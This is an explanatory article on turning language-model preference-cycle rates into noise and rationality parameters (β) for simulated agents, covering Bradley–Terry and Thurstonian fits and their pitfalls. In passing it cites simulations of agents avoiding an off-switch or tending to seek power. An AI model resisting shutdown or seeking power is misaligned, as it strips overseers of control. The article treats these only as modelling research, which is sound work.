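# Converting language-model intransitivity rates into noise and rationality parameters for simulated agents

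## What is measured, what is simulated, and the steps between

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of one). When researchers ask such a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, it sometimes makes circular choices, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers in AI safety also build simulations in which artificial agents pursue goals, and they have to decide how reliably an agent picks the best available action. A modeller could connect the two by treating the circular choices as evidence of how noisy a real model is, expressing that noise as a single number, and assigning that number to the simulated agent.

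The conversion takes a few lines of arithmetic. Whether the resulting agent is as imperfect as the language model depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

### Choices between pairs

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences with forced-choice questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may tend to choose whichever option comes first, and counted the answers. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining choices from a model (prompts, option order, number of repeats, decoding settings).

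In this literature, a model prefers outcome x to outcome y if it chooses x over y. The word "prefers" implies nothing about feelings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, say they mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering generated its choices.

They also supply a real cycle. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one party or another, and their question was which person should be sacrificed. The model gpt-oss-20b selected a male athlete over a male executive, and the male executive over an old woman. Then it selected the old woman over the male athlete, and strongly. ("Preferred" here means "chosen to die", which is grim but makes no difference to the logic.)

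Preferences are transitive if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. The three choices about the car break that rule, so no utility function can represent them. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Here the athlete's number would have to exceed the executive's, the executive's would have to exceed the old woman's, and hers would have to exceed the athlete's, which is impossible. If the model had chosen the athlete over the old woman, assigning 3 to the athlete, 2 to the executive and 1 to the old woman would have worked. A utility function always exists if a chooser can compare every pair in a finite set and its preferences are transitive.

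A utility function built only from a ranking gives the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. For example, utilities of 100, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1. Given some assumptions, choice frequencies can indicate the size of these differences, since an option that wins 95% of the time is presumably further ahead than one that wins 55%.

Economists have a practical reason to dislike cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that a counterparty can use a cycling model to drain money from the person the model acts for. Suppose the model holds C and pays a small fee for each of three swaps, first C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It now holds what it started with, but is three fees poorer, and the counterparty can repeat the process.

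The intransitivity rate is the share of sampled triples of options whose recorded choices form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues reported a rate below 1% for the largest models they tested.

Recording a preference requires a standard for how lopsided a model's answers must be, because the model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this variability is not irrational in itself. A transitive chooser with a fixed order can still make errors. Some cycles will be due to chance if the researcher records one answer per pair, but much of this chance variation averages out if she records the majority of fifty. An intransitivity rate therefore depends on both the model and how its preferences were elicited.

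### Agents with a utility function

Alignment research asks how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and some of it uses simulations small enough to inspect. In one example from DeepMind (2017), an agent moves around a grid that contains an off-switch. The concern is that the agent will learn to avoid interruption because interruption would reduce its reward. Those agents learn by trial and error, but the conversion concerns a simpler kind of agent, a program with a hand-written utility function, a list of actions, and a rule for choosing among them.

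*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a very small example. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that always chooses the outcome with the highest utility stays alive in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require it to be alive.

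A perfect maximizer always takes the best outcome. The common way to loosen this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The modeller has to choose a value for β, the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how moving β from zero to infinity takes the agent from completely random choice to exact maximization. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the agent takes the best outcome about 99.3% of the time when β is 1 and about 51% of the time when β is 0.1.

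### Why not just pick a value?

The simplest setting for the rationality parameter is infinity, which makes every agent a perfect maximizer, but this may mislead a study of danger. In the usual catastrophic scenario, a very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and seizes power along the way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Hot Mess of AI* that this scenario assumes the system remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. They split models' errors into a consistent part (the same wrong answer each time) and an inconsistent part, and found that the inconsistent share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. They conclude that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their models date from 2025, and their measure requires a known right answer, which questions of preference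 lack. Still, if they are even partly right, a simulation full of perfect maximizers overstates the danger of systems steadily pursuing a wrong goal and leaves out the danger of accidents caused by inconsistent behavior.

Noise does not necessarily make agents safer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from an earlier proof that a perfectly rational agent comes to no harm from being able to rewrite itself, because it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. The paper then considers an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, this agent's loss grows exponentially, because a slightly bad rewrite produces an agent that may make a worse one. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each step into the future counts for nine-tenths of the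 step before, the agent can lose at most 10 units. By the paper's formula, which holds up to a constant factor, an ε of 0.01 can grow into that entire loss in about 67 steps, and an ε of 0.001 in about 89. This bound doesn't show that a typical agent would do so badly, but it means that a modeller can't treat perfect maximization as the cautious choice.

Noise can therefore change the result in either direction, so a guessed value is hard to defend, particularly if the author can adjust it until the simulation looks interesting. This complaint is familiar to economists who build agent-based models (simulations of many interacting decision-makers). *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that such models traditionally rely on fixed, hand-written rules, and that the perfectly optimizing agents economists have used instead do not match real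 human behaviour. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, add that modellers seldom measure behavioural parameters separately from the market outcomes those parameters are supposed to explain.

Some modellers base β on data. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) starts from experiments on people, which put β between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. Values in its simulation are around half a US cent, so it divides that range by 0.005 to get 800 to 3,200, and uses 1,000. This is more principled than guessing, and the paper reports the wide range openly. But the data come from humans, and a modeller whose agent stands in for a language model would naturally want to do the same with language-model data.

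Not every simulation needs calibration. Turner and Tadepalli's tendency also holds for an agent that picks among the three outcomes at random, since two of the three keep it alive. A claim about what most agents tend to do may hold for almost any β. Calibration is worthwhile when the modeller wants a quantity, such as how often an agent disables its off-switch or how many steps pass before it does.

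### From answers to β

The route runs from answers to choice frequencies, from frequencies to fitted utilities and noise, and from there to the agent's β.

Chawla and colleagues asked each model to compare every pair of 50 items under four wordings and in both orders, sampling each combination several times. Counting the answers gives the share that favoured each item in a pair. The intransitivity rate reduces this table of shares to a single number, so a modeller who has only the published rate must assume something about the frequencies behind it.

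The modeller next fits a choice model, a formula that turns utilities and a noise level into choice probabilities, by finding the values that best reproduce the observed shares. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next according to a normal distribution. The other common option is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores. It leads more directly to a Boltzmann-rational agent. If a language model picks A over B in 73 of 100 answers, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A about one unit above B. An agent with β set to 1 then takes the better of two actions one unit apart 73% of the time.

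The way language models work gives some support to these middle steps. Buchanan and Foster prove that when a model answers with a single token, the standard sampling rule is exactly a choice model of this family. The model's internal scores for the tokens serve as utilities, and the decoding temperature (the setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities) fixes the size of the random error. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) treats the rationality parameter β as the analogue of inverse temperature, but it assumes that the internal scores are proportional to expected utility. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and much of the difficulty of the conversion comes from that assumption.

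A limited search found no published simulation that converts an intransitivity rate all the way into an agent's β, though it may have missed one. The pipeline is therefore a reconstruction from published parts, and the most similar published work differs from it in instructive ways.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaces the language models in large simulated societies with small statistical stand-ins. In his main example, a simulated economy, each household decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. He gave DeepSeek the simulation's prompts and fitted a twelve-parameter stand-in to its decisions. His data come from the setting he wants to simulate, so he doesn't need to transfer a number from a questionnaire. Yee and Koh, by contrast, measure traits such as loss aversion and trend-following in language models and transfer them to a simulated asset market,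 where trend-following produces price momentum that their rational agents do not. These traits push choices in a definite direction, so they are not equivalent to β, which describes scatter.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) is perhaps the closest in approach to the full conversion. It fits noisy-choice parameters to language models' behaviour in repeated decision tasks, then compares the fitted model's behaviour with theirs on held-out cases. On some sequences designed to be difficult, the language models did not follow the fitted rule. Anyone attempting the full conversion would want a similar held-out comparison.

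### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the conversion concludes that a simulated agent with the fitted β is as imperfect as the language model. It needs all of the following:

1. The cycles are random error around one ranking.
2. The error has the form that the fitted model assumes, and it comes from the language model rather than from the elicitation.
3. The fitted number keeps its meaning among the simulator's rewards, options and time steps.
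4. Noise in answering questions equals noise in acting.

Later sections test the premises in this order. Each needs testing because the fitting procedure returns a best-fitting number for almost any table of choices, with no automatic warning when a premise is false.

Chawla and colleagues reject premise 1, which they say most earlier work takes for granted. They propose that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that different answers may follow different rankings. A mixture of rankings can produce cycles without any error, so a modeller who fitted a noise level to it would mistake disagreement between the rankings for error.

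Premise 2 makes one claim about the shape of the error and another about its source. On the first, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to noisy-choice models of people because human mistakes are systematic. The framing of a question or the prospect of a loss pushes choices in a predictable direction, which random noise cannot represent. Language models could well have systematic errors of their own. On the second, if a researcher can change the fitted noise by swapping two options or lowering the decoding temperature, some of that noise comes from her procedure.

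Pac-Man gives the clearest example of the problem with premise 3. If the author rescales the utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, the ranking and proportions stay the same, but an agent with β at 1 takes the best outcome 51% of the time instead of 99.3%. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits the same kind of parameter to language models playing games. Multiplying all payoffs by a factor divides the fitted parameter by that factor, so the paper also reports a version adjusted for payoff size. Even with this adjustment, it avoids comparing its estimates with human ones. A questionnaire with items on parrots and property rights has no payoffs to adjust by, so the modeller must decide what one unit of fitted utility corresponds to in her simulator.

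On premise 4, a one-letter answer does not commit the model to any later action. Buchanan and Foster liken such answers to fast, associative judgement in people, as opposed to deliberation. A simulated agent acts repeatedly in a world that its earlier actions have changed, so its errors may cancel out or accumulate. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent over longer runs of actions, which gives some reason to expect the noise in one-letter answers to differ from the noise in an agent's actions, but does not establish by how much.

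## The choice models and their noise parameters

Researchers use several choice models that make nearly the same predictions for most pairs of options. The models differ in where they put the noise, which determines whether fitting one gives a number that a simulated agent can use as its β.

### One utility plus a fresh error

In an independent-noise model, each option has one fixed utility, but the chooser never acts on that utility alone. At every choice it adds a fresh random error to each option's utility, independent of all the other errors, and takes the option with the larger total. It chooses x over y if

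u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y)

where u is the fixed utility and ε is the error. The same chooser can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, and does so more often when the utilities are close.

Economists place these models within a wider class, the general random utility model, in which each choice follows a ranking drawn from any probability distribution over rankings. Papers define "random utility model" differently. Chawla and colleagues use the term only when the errors are independent and all follow one distribution. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) also includes models whose error distributions differ in shape or whose errors depend on one another. A result proved for the narrower class can fail in the wider one.

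Now suppose the errors follow normal distributions (bell curves), with variance σx² for x and σy² for y, and write μx and μy for the two utilities. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, and their variances add. So x's lead over y has mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and x wins whenever the lead is positive. This gives the Thurstonian formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

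Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If x's utility is 1 higher than y's and each option has a variance of 0.5, the denominator is 1 and x is chosen 84% of the time. With the same utilities, raising y's variance to 8.5 makes the denominator 3, and x is chosen only 63% of the time.

The other standard case uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a short derivation that turns the choice into a race. If ε is a standard Gumbel error, then e^(−ε) behaves like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely at every moment and happens once per unit of time on average. Adding the utility changes the rate of the event from 1 to exp(u(x)), and the option with the largest total is the one with the shortest wait. Imagine two alarm clocks that ring at random, one at rate exp(u(x))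 and the other at rate exp(u(y)). The chance that x's clock rings first is its share of the combined rate:

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

Dividing through by exp(u(x)) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))), the logistic function of the utility difference. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

If every error is s times as large, the chooser's decision is the same as if the errors were standard and the utilities were divided by s. Writing β for 1/s gives

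P(x over y) = exp(βu(x)) / (exp(βu(x)) + exp(βu(y)))

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. The choice temperature, 1/β, is simply the size of the Gumbel error. The race also works with more than two clocks, so the same errors produce the Boltzmann rule for a menu of any length.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives both formulas from the same general form by changing only the error distribution. It also notes that developers use the Bradley–Terry version to fine-tune language models on people's comparisons of answers.

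If we stretch the normal curve by a factor of 1.7, its probabilities stay within about one percentage point of the logistic ones, so the choice between the two formulas barely matters in the middle of the range. It matters much more for rare errors. At a utility gap of 6, the chooser takes the worse option about once in 400 choices under the logistic formula and about once in 4,800 under the stretched normal. The two formulas will be hard to tell apart from a questionnaire with ten answers per pair, but they would produce very different totals in a simulation that counts rare disasters.

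### Why the Boltzmann rule?

Convenience explains much of the Boltzmann rule's popularity, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report two more principled justifications.

One justification for the Boltzmann model is maximum entropy. Suppose a modeller knows only that the agent earns 6.6 on average from Pac-Man's three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. The one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, is about 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, which are the Boltzmann probabilities with β at 0.1. Any other set would assume information that the modeller does not have.

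The other is effortful deliberation. An agent chooses at random unless it spends effort finding out which option is best. Suppose this effort carries a penalty of 1/β for each unit by which the agent reduces the entropy of its choice. An agent that maximizes expected utility minus this penalty follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, with a high β when deliberation takes little effort.

Both arguments lead to the same mathematical problem, maximizing expected utility plus 1/β times entropy, but they have different weaknesses. The maximum-entropy argument assumes that the modeller knows only one average. Someone with a full table of a language model's choices knows far more, and if the table departs from the Boltzmann pattern, the argument gives her no reason to impose it. The deliberation argument suits a chooser that can think harder when the decision is worth the effort. A language model that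 must answer with a single token does about the same amount of computation whatever the stakes, so the argument seems a poor fit for one-letter answers. It may suit models that reason at length before they answer.

The rule also implies that the odds between two options should not change when a third is added, because each option's probability is its share of a total. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested it by asking twelve language models to choose between two investment portfolios, then adding a third that was worse than both. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on an index where 1 means that the odds between the original two did not change. If the odds changed by the same factor in every comparison, that factor would be about 15 for a score of 0.12 and 1.17 for a score of 0.92.

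This happens even though the sampling rule has exactly the Boltzmann form. The odds between two tokens are fixed within one prompt, but adding an option changes the prompt, which shifts the model's internal scores. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. This complicates the conversion because β is meant to capture how strongly differences in utility govern choice.

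### A common scale, a variance for each option, or a lapse rate

The word "noise" can refer to any of three parameters. A common scale, β, applies to every choice. A separate variance for each option, as in the Thurstonian formula, makes some options harder to judge than others. A lapse rate is the fraction of choices made by coin flip, regardless of the stakes.

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, developed the lapse formula for contests between players or animals:

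p = α/2 + (1 − α) × logistic(score difference)

The winner is random with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter α, called "luck", is 0 in a game where an infinitely good player always wins and 1 in roulette. Chawla and colleagues borrowed the formula because language models often refuse to choose, particularly in hard ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random.

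The table shows how often the better option wins under each kind of noise.

| Kind of noise | Utility gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale, β = 1 | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Common scale, β = 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 95% |
| Lapse rate of 0.2, β = 1 | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| Option variances 0.5 and 0.5 | 84% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Option variances 0.5 and 8.5 | 63% | 84% | 98% |

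Errors from a common scale become rarer as the stakes rise, but lapses do not. An agent with a lapse rate of 0.2 takes the worse of two actions at least 10% of the time, even if that action destroys the agent.

Mistaking a lapse rate for a scale can therefore make a simulated agent too erratic when the gap between options is small and too reliable when it is large. Suppose a language model follows the table's third row, and a researcher tests it only on pairs with a gap of 6. The better option wins 90% of the time, so fitting β alone gives 0.36. At a gap of 1, her simulated agent will pick the better option 59% of the time, compared with 68% for the language model. At a gap of 20, the agent will err less than once in a thousand choices, while the language model will err one time in ten. With enough data on both close and lopsided pairs, a researcher can fit the two parameters together, as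 Jerdee and Newman did for sports and animal hierarchies. They found little sign of luck in most sports but often some in the hierarchies.

A model that gives each option its own variance can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Let A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and give A and B a variance of 0.5 and C a variance of 8.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time, when strong transitivity would require at least 84%. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, shows that normal errors guarantee only a weaker property: A must beat C more often than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong version, which is true in their narrow sense of the term but not for a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. A violation of strong transitivity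 is therefore evidence against a single noise scale for all options, but it does not rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

If the errors are unequal and not normal, an independent-noise model can produce a persistent cycle. Makhijani and Ugander give an example with three dice. Die A has four sides marked 4 and two marked 0, die B has every side marked 3, and die C has two sides marked 6 and four marked 2. A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A five-ninths of the time. If each roll is treated as a noisy utility, every option has a fixed average and independent errors, yet the chooser's majority choices form a cycle however often a researcher repeats the question. This can't happen with normal errors, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

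Assuming independent errors is also restrictive. He and Natenzon retell an old story in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Offered the same bicycle with a bell, the child clearly prefers it to the plain one but still hesitates over the pony. This is impossible under a common scale. If the plain bicycle ties with the pony, and the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one 99% of the time, it must also beat the pony 99% of the time. The natural explanation is that the errors on the two bicycles move together, so they cancel when the child compares the two.

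### What the choices can identify

Researchers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. If x was chosen in k of n answers and the formula gives x a probability of p, the pair adds k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, which is summed over all pairs. A computer adjusts the utilities to maximize this sum.

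Suppose a language model answers 100 times on each of three pairs, choosing A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 80 times. The first two counts each suggest a utility gap of about 1, so A should lead C by about 2 and win 88% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit has two gaps of about 0.82, which predict 69%, 69% and 84% and so match none of the three counts. A reader who sees only the fitted utilities cannot detect this mismatch.

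The search is easy because the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave, so it has no false peaks where a computer could get stuck. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle in which each of three options beats the next more than half the time. A model that allows such cycles therefore requires a harder search.

Even a perfect fit cannot determine the utilities' starting point, their scale, or the sign of β. Adding 5 to every utility changes no probability, so researchers fix the starting point by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. The scale is a bigger problem because dividing every utility by ten, as in the Pac-Man example, has the same effect on choices as dividing β by ten. Choices therefore determine only the product of β and the utility difference, and a researcher has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities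 by convention before estimating the other. The sign of β is undetermined because an agent with reversed utilities and a negative β would choose identically. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a related result that, for people, even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out that someone is working against their own goals.

An error in the assumed scale carries over into whatever the researcher does with the utilities. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tries to recover an expert's beliefs, expressed as a probability distribution, from comparisons between possible values, and treats the logarithm of the expert's probability density as the utility. If the researcher assumes errors twice as large as they are, the estimated logarithm doubles, which squares the density and makes the expert appear far more certain than she is. The paper states the noise level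 explicitly for this reason.

The usual Bradley–Terry convention sets β to 1, so the utilities reflect the noise, and a more erratic language model has utilities that are closer together. Jerdee and Newman instead fix the spread of the scores so that a typical pair is one unit apart, and then estimate β. Their estimates are 0.68 for Scrabble tournaments, 1.17 for online chess and about 100 for dominance contests among captive hyenas. They warn that these values depend on who is competing. A tournament restricted to chess masters would have a low β, even though chess has many levels of skill.

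The same warning applies to questionnaires. Under Jerdee and Newman's convention, β depends on both the chooser and the list of options. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A list with such contrasts would give a language model a high β, while a list of 500 nearly equivalent kitchen appliances would give the same model a low one.

Buchanan and Foster avoid part of this problem because their options have a natural unit. Their formula values a portfolio by its expected return in percentage points, minus a penalty for risk. They can still estimate only the ratio of the utility scale to the decoding temperature from choices, but they set the temperature to 1, so they can solve for the scale. When one portfolio is better by one point, Gemma 4 31B chooses it about 81% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 51%. These rates are comparable across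 models because a percentage point is the same for all of them.

### A model that never changes its answer

Suppose a language model picks A over B in all ten of its answers. The probability of this result is 94% if the utility gap is 5 and 99.95% if the gap is 10, and it keeps rising as the gap grows. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and the estimated gap grows without limit. If the researcher has fixed the scale of the utilities, the estimate of β grows without limit instead.

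This can happen across a whole table of choices. Jerdee and Newman note that every estimate stays finite only if a chain of wins leads from each option to every other, so even the best option must lose at least once. If a language model's choices always follow a single ranking, no chain of wins leads from any option to one ranked above it, and the condition is not met.

An infinite β could be correct for such a model, since a perfect maximizer would be perfectly consistent. But a chooser with a gap of 5 would also probably give ten identical answers, and the researcher can't tell the two apart. The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution the researcher sets before seeing the data to describe which values are plausible. Jerdee and Newman use a normal prior under which the gap between two options has a standard deviation of 1. With β fixed at 1, the most probable gap after ten wins out of ten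 is then 1.63, and A's predicted win rate is 84%. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 instead, the same data give a gap of 3.28 and a win rate of 96%. Changing the prior alone therefore cuts the predicted error rate from 16% to under 4%.

More data weaken the prior's influence, but if a model's answers never vary, more data only push the estimate higher. Chawla and colleagues use a normal prior on their scores and a prior on the lapse rate that mildly favours values away from 0 and 1. With answers on all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, these priors should distort the estimates little where the answers vary. Their influence is greatest for the most consistent models, which are often the largest and so the ones a modeller would most like to imitate.

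For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores for the tokens "A" and "B" directly, so they obtained a finite gap even where sampling would return the same letter every time. For closed models, they had to rely mostly on repeated answers.

### The fit in *Utility Engineering*

A modeller is most likely to start from Mazeika and colleagues' fit. For most experiments, they asked each prompt ten times at a decoding temperature of 1.0, the default setting. They averaged the answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent.

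Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Sampling each pair ten times in each order would require nearly 2.5 million queries for every language model, so the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They first asked about a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then queried a batch of new pairs whose outcomes had close fitted utilities and had been compared few times, refitted the model, and repeated the process. They report that this gave higher accuracy than random pairs for the same number of queries.

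Close pairs are informative because a language model's answers are least consistent on them, so answers collected this way look noisier than answers on random pairs would. The fit can account for this if its formula is right, but a raw count of inconsistent answers cannot. An optional last step fills in missing pairs with the fit's confident predictions and then repeats the fit. A modeller who wants to measure noise should leave this step out, since it adds certainty that was not in the language model's answers.

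The result is a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all. To test them, Mazeika and colleagues used them to predict the language model's preferences on pairs held out of the fit. They reduced both the predictions and the observed frequencies to which outcome was preferred, and counted how often the two agreed. This accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model.

Accuracy is a good test of the ranking, but high accuracy provides almost no evidence that the noise level is right. A prediction of 51% and a prediction of 99% count the same if the favoured outcome wins, and doubling every variance in the fit would not change which outcome is favoured.

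Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same choice model to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using 144 classroom scenarios. With fewer options, he could ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each, five times in each order. The fitted utilities gave the right verdict for 92.79% of pairs, and some of the roughly 740 errors may be due to sampling. If GPT-5.1 has a 55% chance of choosing one scenario, ten answers will show a majority for the other about a quarter of the time. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies would show how much of the remaining error comes from the choice model itself, and would also test how the model treats noise.

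The main obstacle to the conversion is that the fit has a separate variance for each outcome, so it contains no single rationality parameter to export. Averaging the 500 variances would not produce one, because their size depends on the scale chosen for the utilities, and the average would hide the differences that the model was built to capture. A modeller also cannot reuse the variances directly, because they belong to specific outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, that her simulator does not include.

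A partial solution is to predict variances for new options. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a language model's internal activations as input, to estimate the mean and variance of an outcome from its description. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the direct fit. A modeller with access to the weights could describe her simulator's actions in words and apply the same method, but here too the accuracy test does not establish that the predicted variances are right.

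If she wants a single β, she can refit the raw answers with a common scale. Without them, she has to work backwards from a published summary such as the cycle rate.

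## Calculating a noise parameter from a cycle rate

A modeller who has only a published cycle rate can calculate a noise parameter by assuming that the language model's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The calculation has an exact solution, but it gives wrong answers in several common situations, usually without any sign of the error.

### From choice probabilities to a cycle rate

Suppose a language model answers three questions, choosing between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A, and no answer influences another. Let p be the probability that it picks A over B, q that it picks B over C, and r that it picks C over A. The answers form a cycle if all three of these choices happen or if all three go the other way:

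cycle rate = pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

If the model flips a coin each time, both products are 1/8 and the rate is 1/4.

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × utility difference). The three utility differences around the triangle sum to zero, so the three odds multiply to 1. The two products are therefore equal, and the cycle rate is 2pqr. This means cycles in the two directions are equally likely, even though one needs a single large mistake (C beating A) and the other needs two smaller ones (B beating A and C beating B).

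Now put A, B and C at equal distances, with a utility gap of d between neighbours, and write x for βd. Then

cycle rate = 2 × logistic(x)² × (1 − logistic(2x))

| x | Cycle rate | Worse option wins, neighbouring pair | Worse option wins, A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 27% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 18% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 12% | 1.8% |
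| 2.57 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

A language model with a low cycle rate can still make quite a lot of errors. At a cycle rate of 1%, it picks the worse of two neighbouring options about once in 14 answers.

### Inverting the formula

To go from a rate to x, write C for the cycle rate and s for e^x + e^(−x). The formula simplifies to C = 2/(s(s + 2)), which is a quadratic equation in s, and solving it gives

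x = arccosh((√(1 + 2/C) − 1)/2)

For cycle rates C of 1% or less, ½ ln(2/C) is within 0.1 of the exact value of x. Halving a small rate therefore adds only about 0.35 to x.

Suppose a modeller reads that a language model has a cycle rate of 1%. Using the formula, she gets an x of 2.57, but x is the product of β and the gap between options, so she needs to know the gap to calculate β. She is simulating Pac-Man with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and assumes that neighbouring outcomes in the game are as far apart for her agent as neighbouring options on the questionnaire were for the language model. The gap is then 5, so β is 2.57/5, or about 0.51, and the agent takes the best outcome 92% of the time.

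This is the whole conversion. Everything that follows is about what the 1% depends on besides the language model's noise.

### The same agent on different lists

An agent with β fixed at 1 has a cycle rate of 12.7% if the options on its questionnaire are one unit apart, and 1.0% if they are 2.57 units apart. A modeller who compared the two rates without knowing the spacing would conclude that the agent was far noisier in the first case, even though it had not changed.

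In real questionnaires, researchers sample triples at random, so the options in a triple are usually not evenly spaced. Suppose the options' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and β is again 1. The average gap between neighbours in a triple is 2.5, and the formula gives a cycle rate of 1.1% for that gap. The true average rate is 3.7%, because triples whose utilities are close together produce most of the cycles. A modeller who inverted the formula at 3.7% and divided by the average gap would get a β of 0.74 instead of 1. If the utilities ranged from 0 to 20 instead, the true rate would fall to about 1.1%.

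The effect of spacing also appears in data. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge which of two other language models had answered an instruction better, and looked for cycles among triples of models on about 800 instructions. The judge's preferences formed a cycle on 0.25% of instructions for a triple whose win rates on a public leaderboard were far apart (51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7%), and on 2.86% for a triple whose win rates were close (26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%). Inverting these cycle rates gives x values of 3.3 and 2.0 for the same judge. The lower rate amounts to two instructions, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the formula's prediction.

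A modeller could correct for spacing if she knew the utilities of the options on the questionnaire. But she would need the choice data to estimate them, and if she had that data, she would not need the cycle rate.

### Repeated answers

The formula assumes one answer per pair, so it misreads a rate that comes from majorities of repeated answers.

When x = 1, the language model picks the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. With one answer per pair, the cycle rate is 12.7%. If the researcher instead records the majority of 11 answers for each pair, the better neighbour wins about 95% of the time, A beats C 99.92% of the time, and the cycle rate drops to about 0.3%. A modeller who puts 0.3% into the formula gets an x of 3.2. In the Pac-Man simulation, her agent would take the best outcome 96% of the time, whereas an agent as noisy as the language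 model would take it 67% of the time.

The correction can be large. If a published rate of 1% comes from majorities of 11 answers, x is about 0.83 instead of 2.57, so the language model picks the worse of two neighbouring options 30% of the time instead of 7%. As the number of repeats grows, a Bradley–Terry chooser's cycle rate approaches zero for any β above zero, provided no two options are tied. A very low rate can therefore result from a consistent language model or from many repeats per pair.

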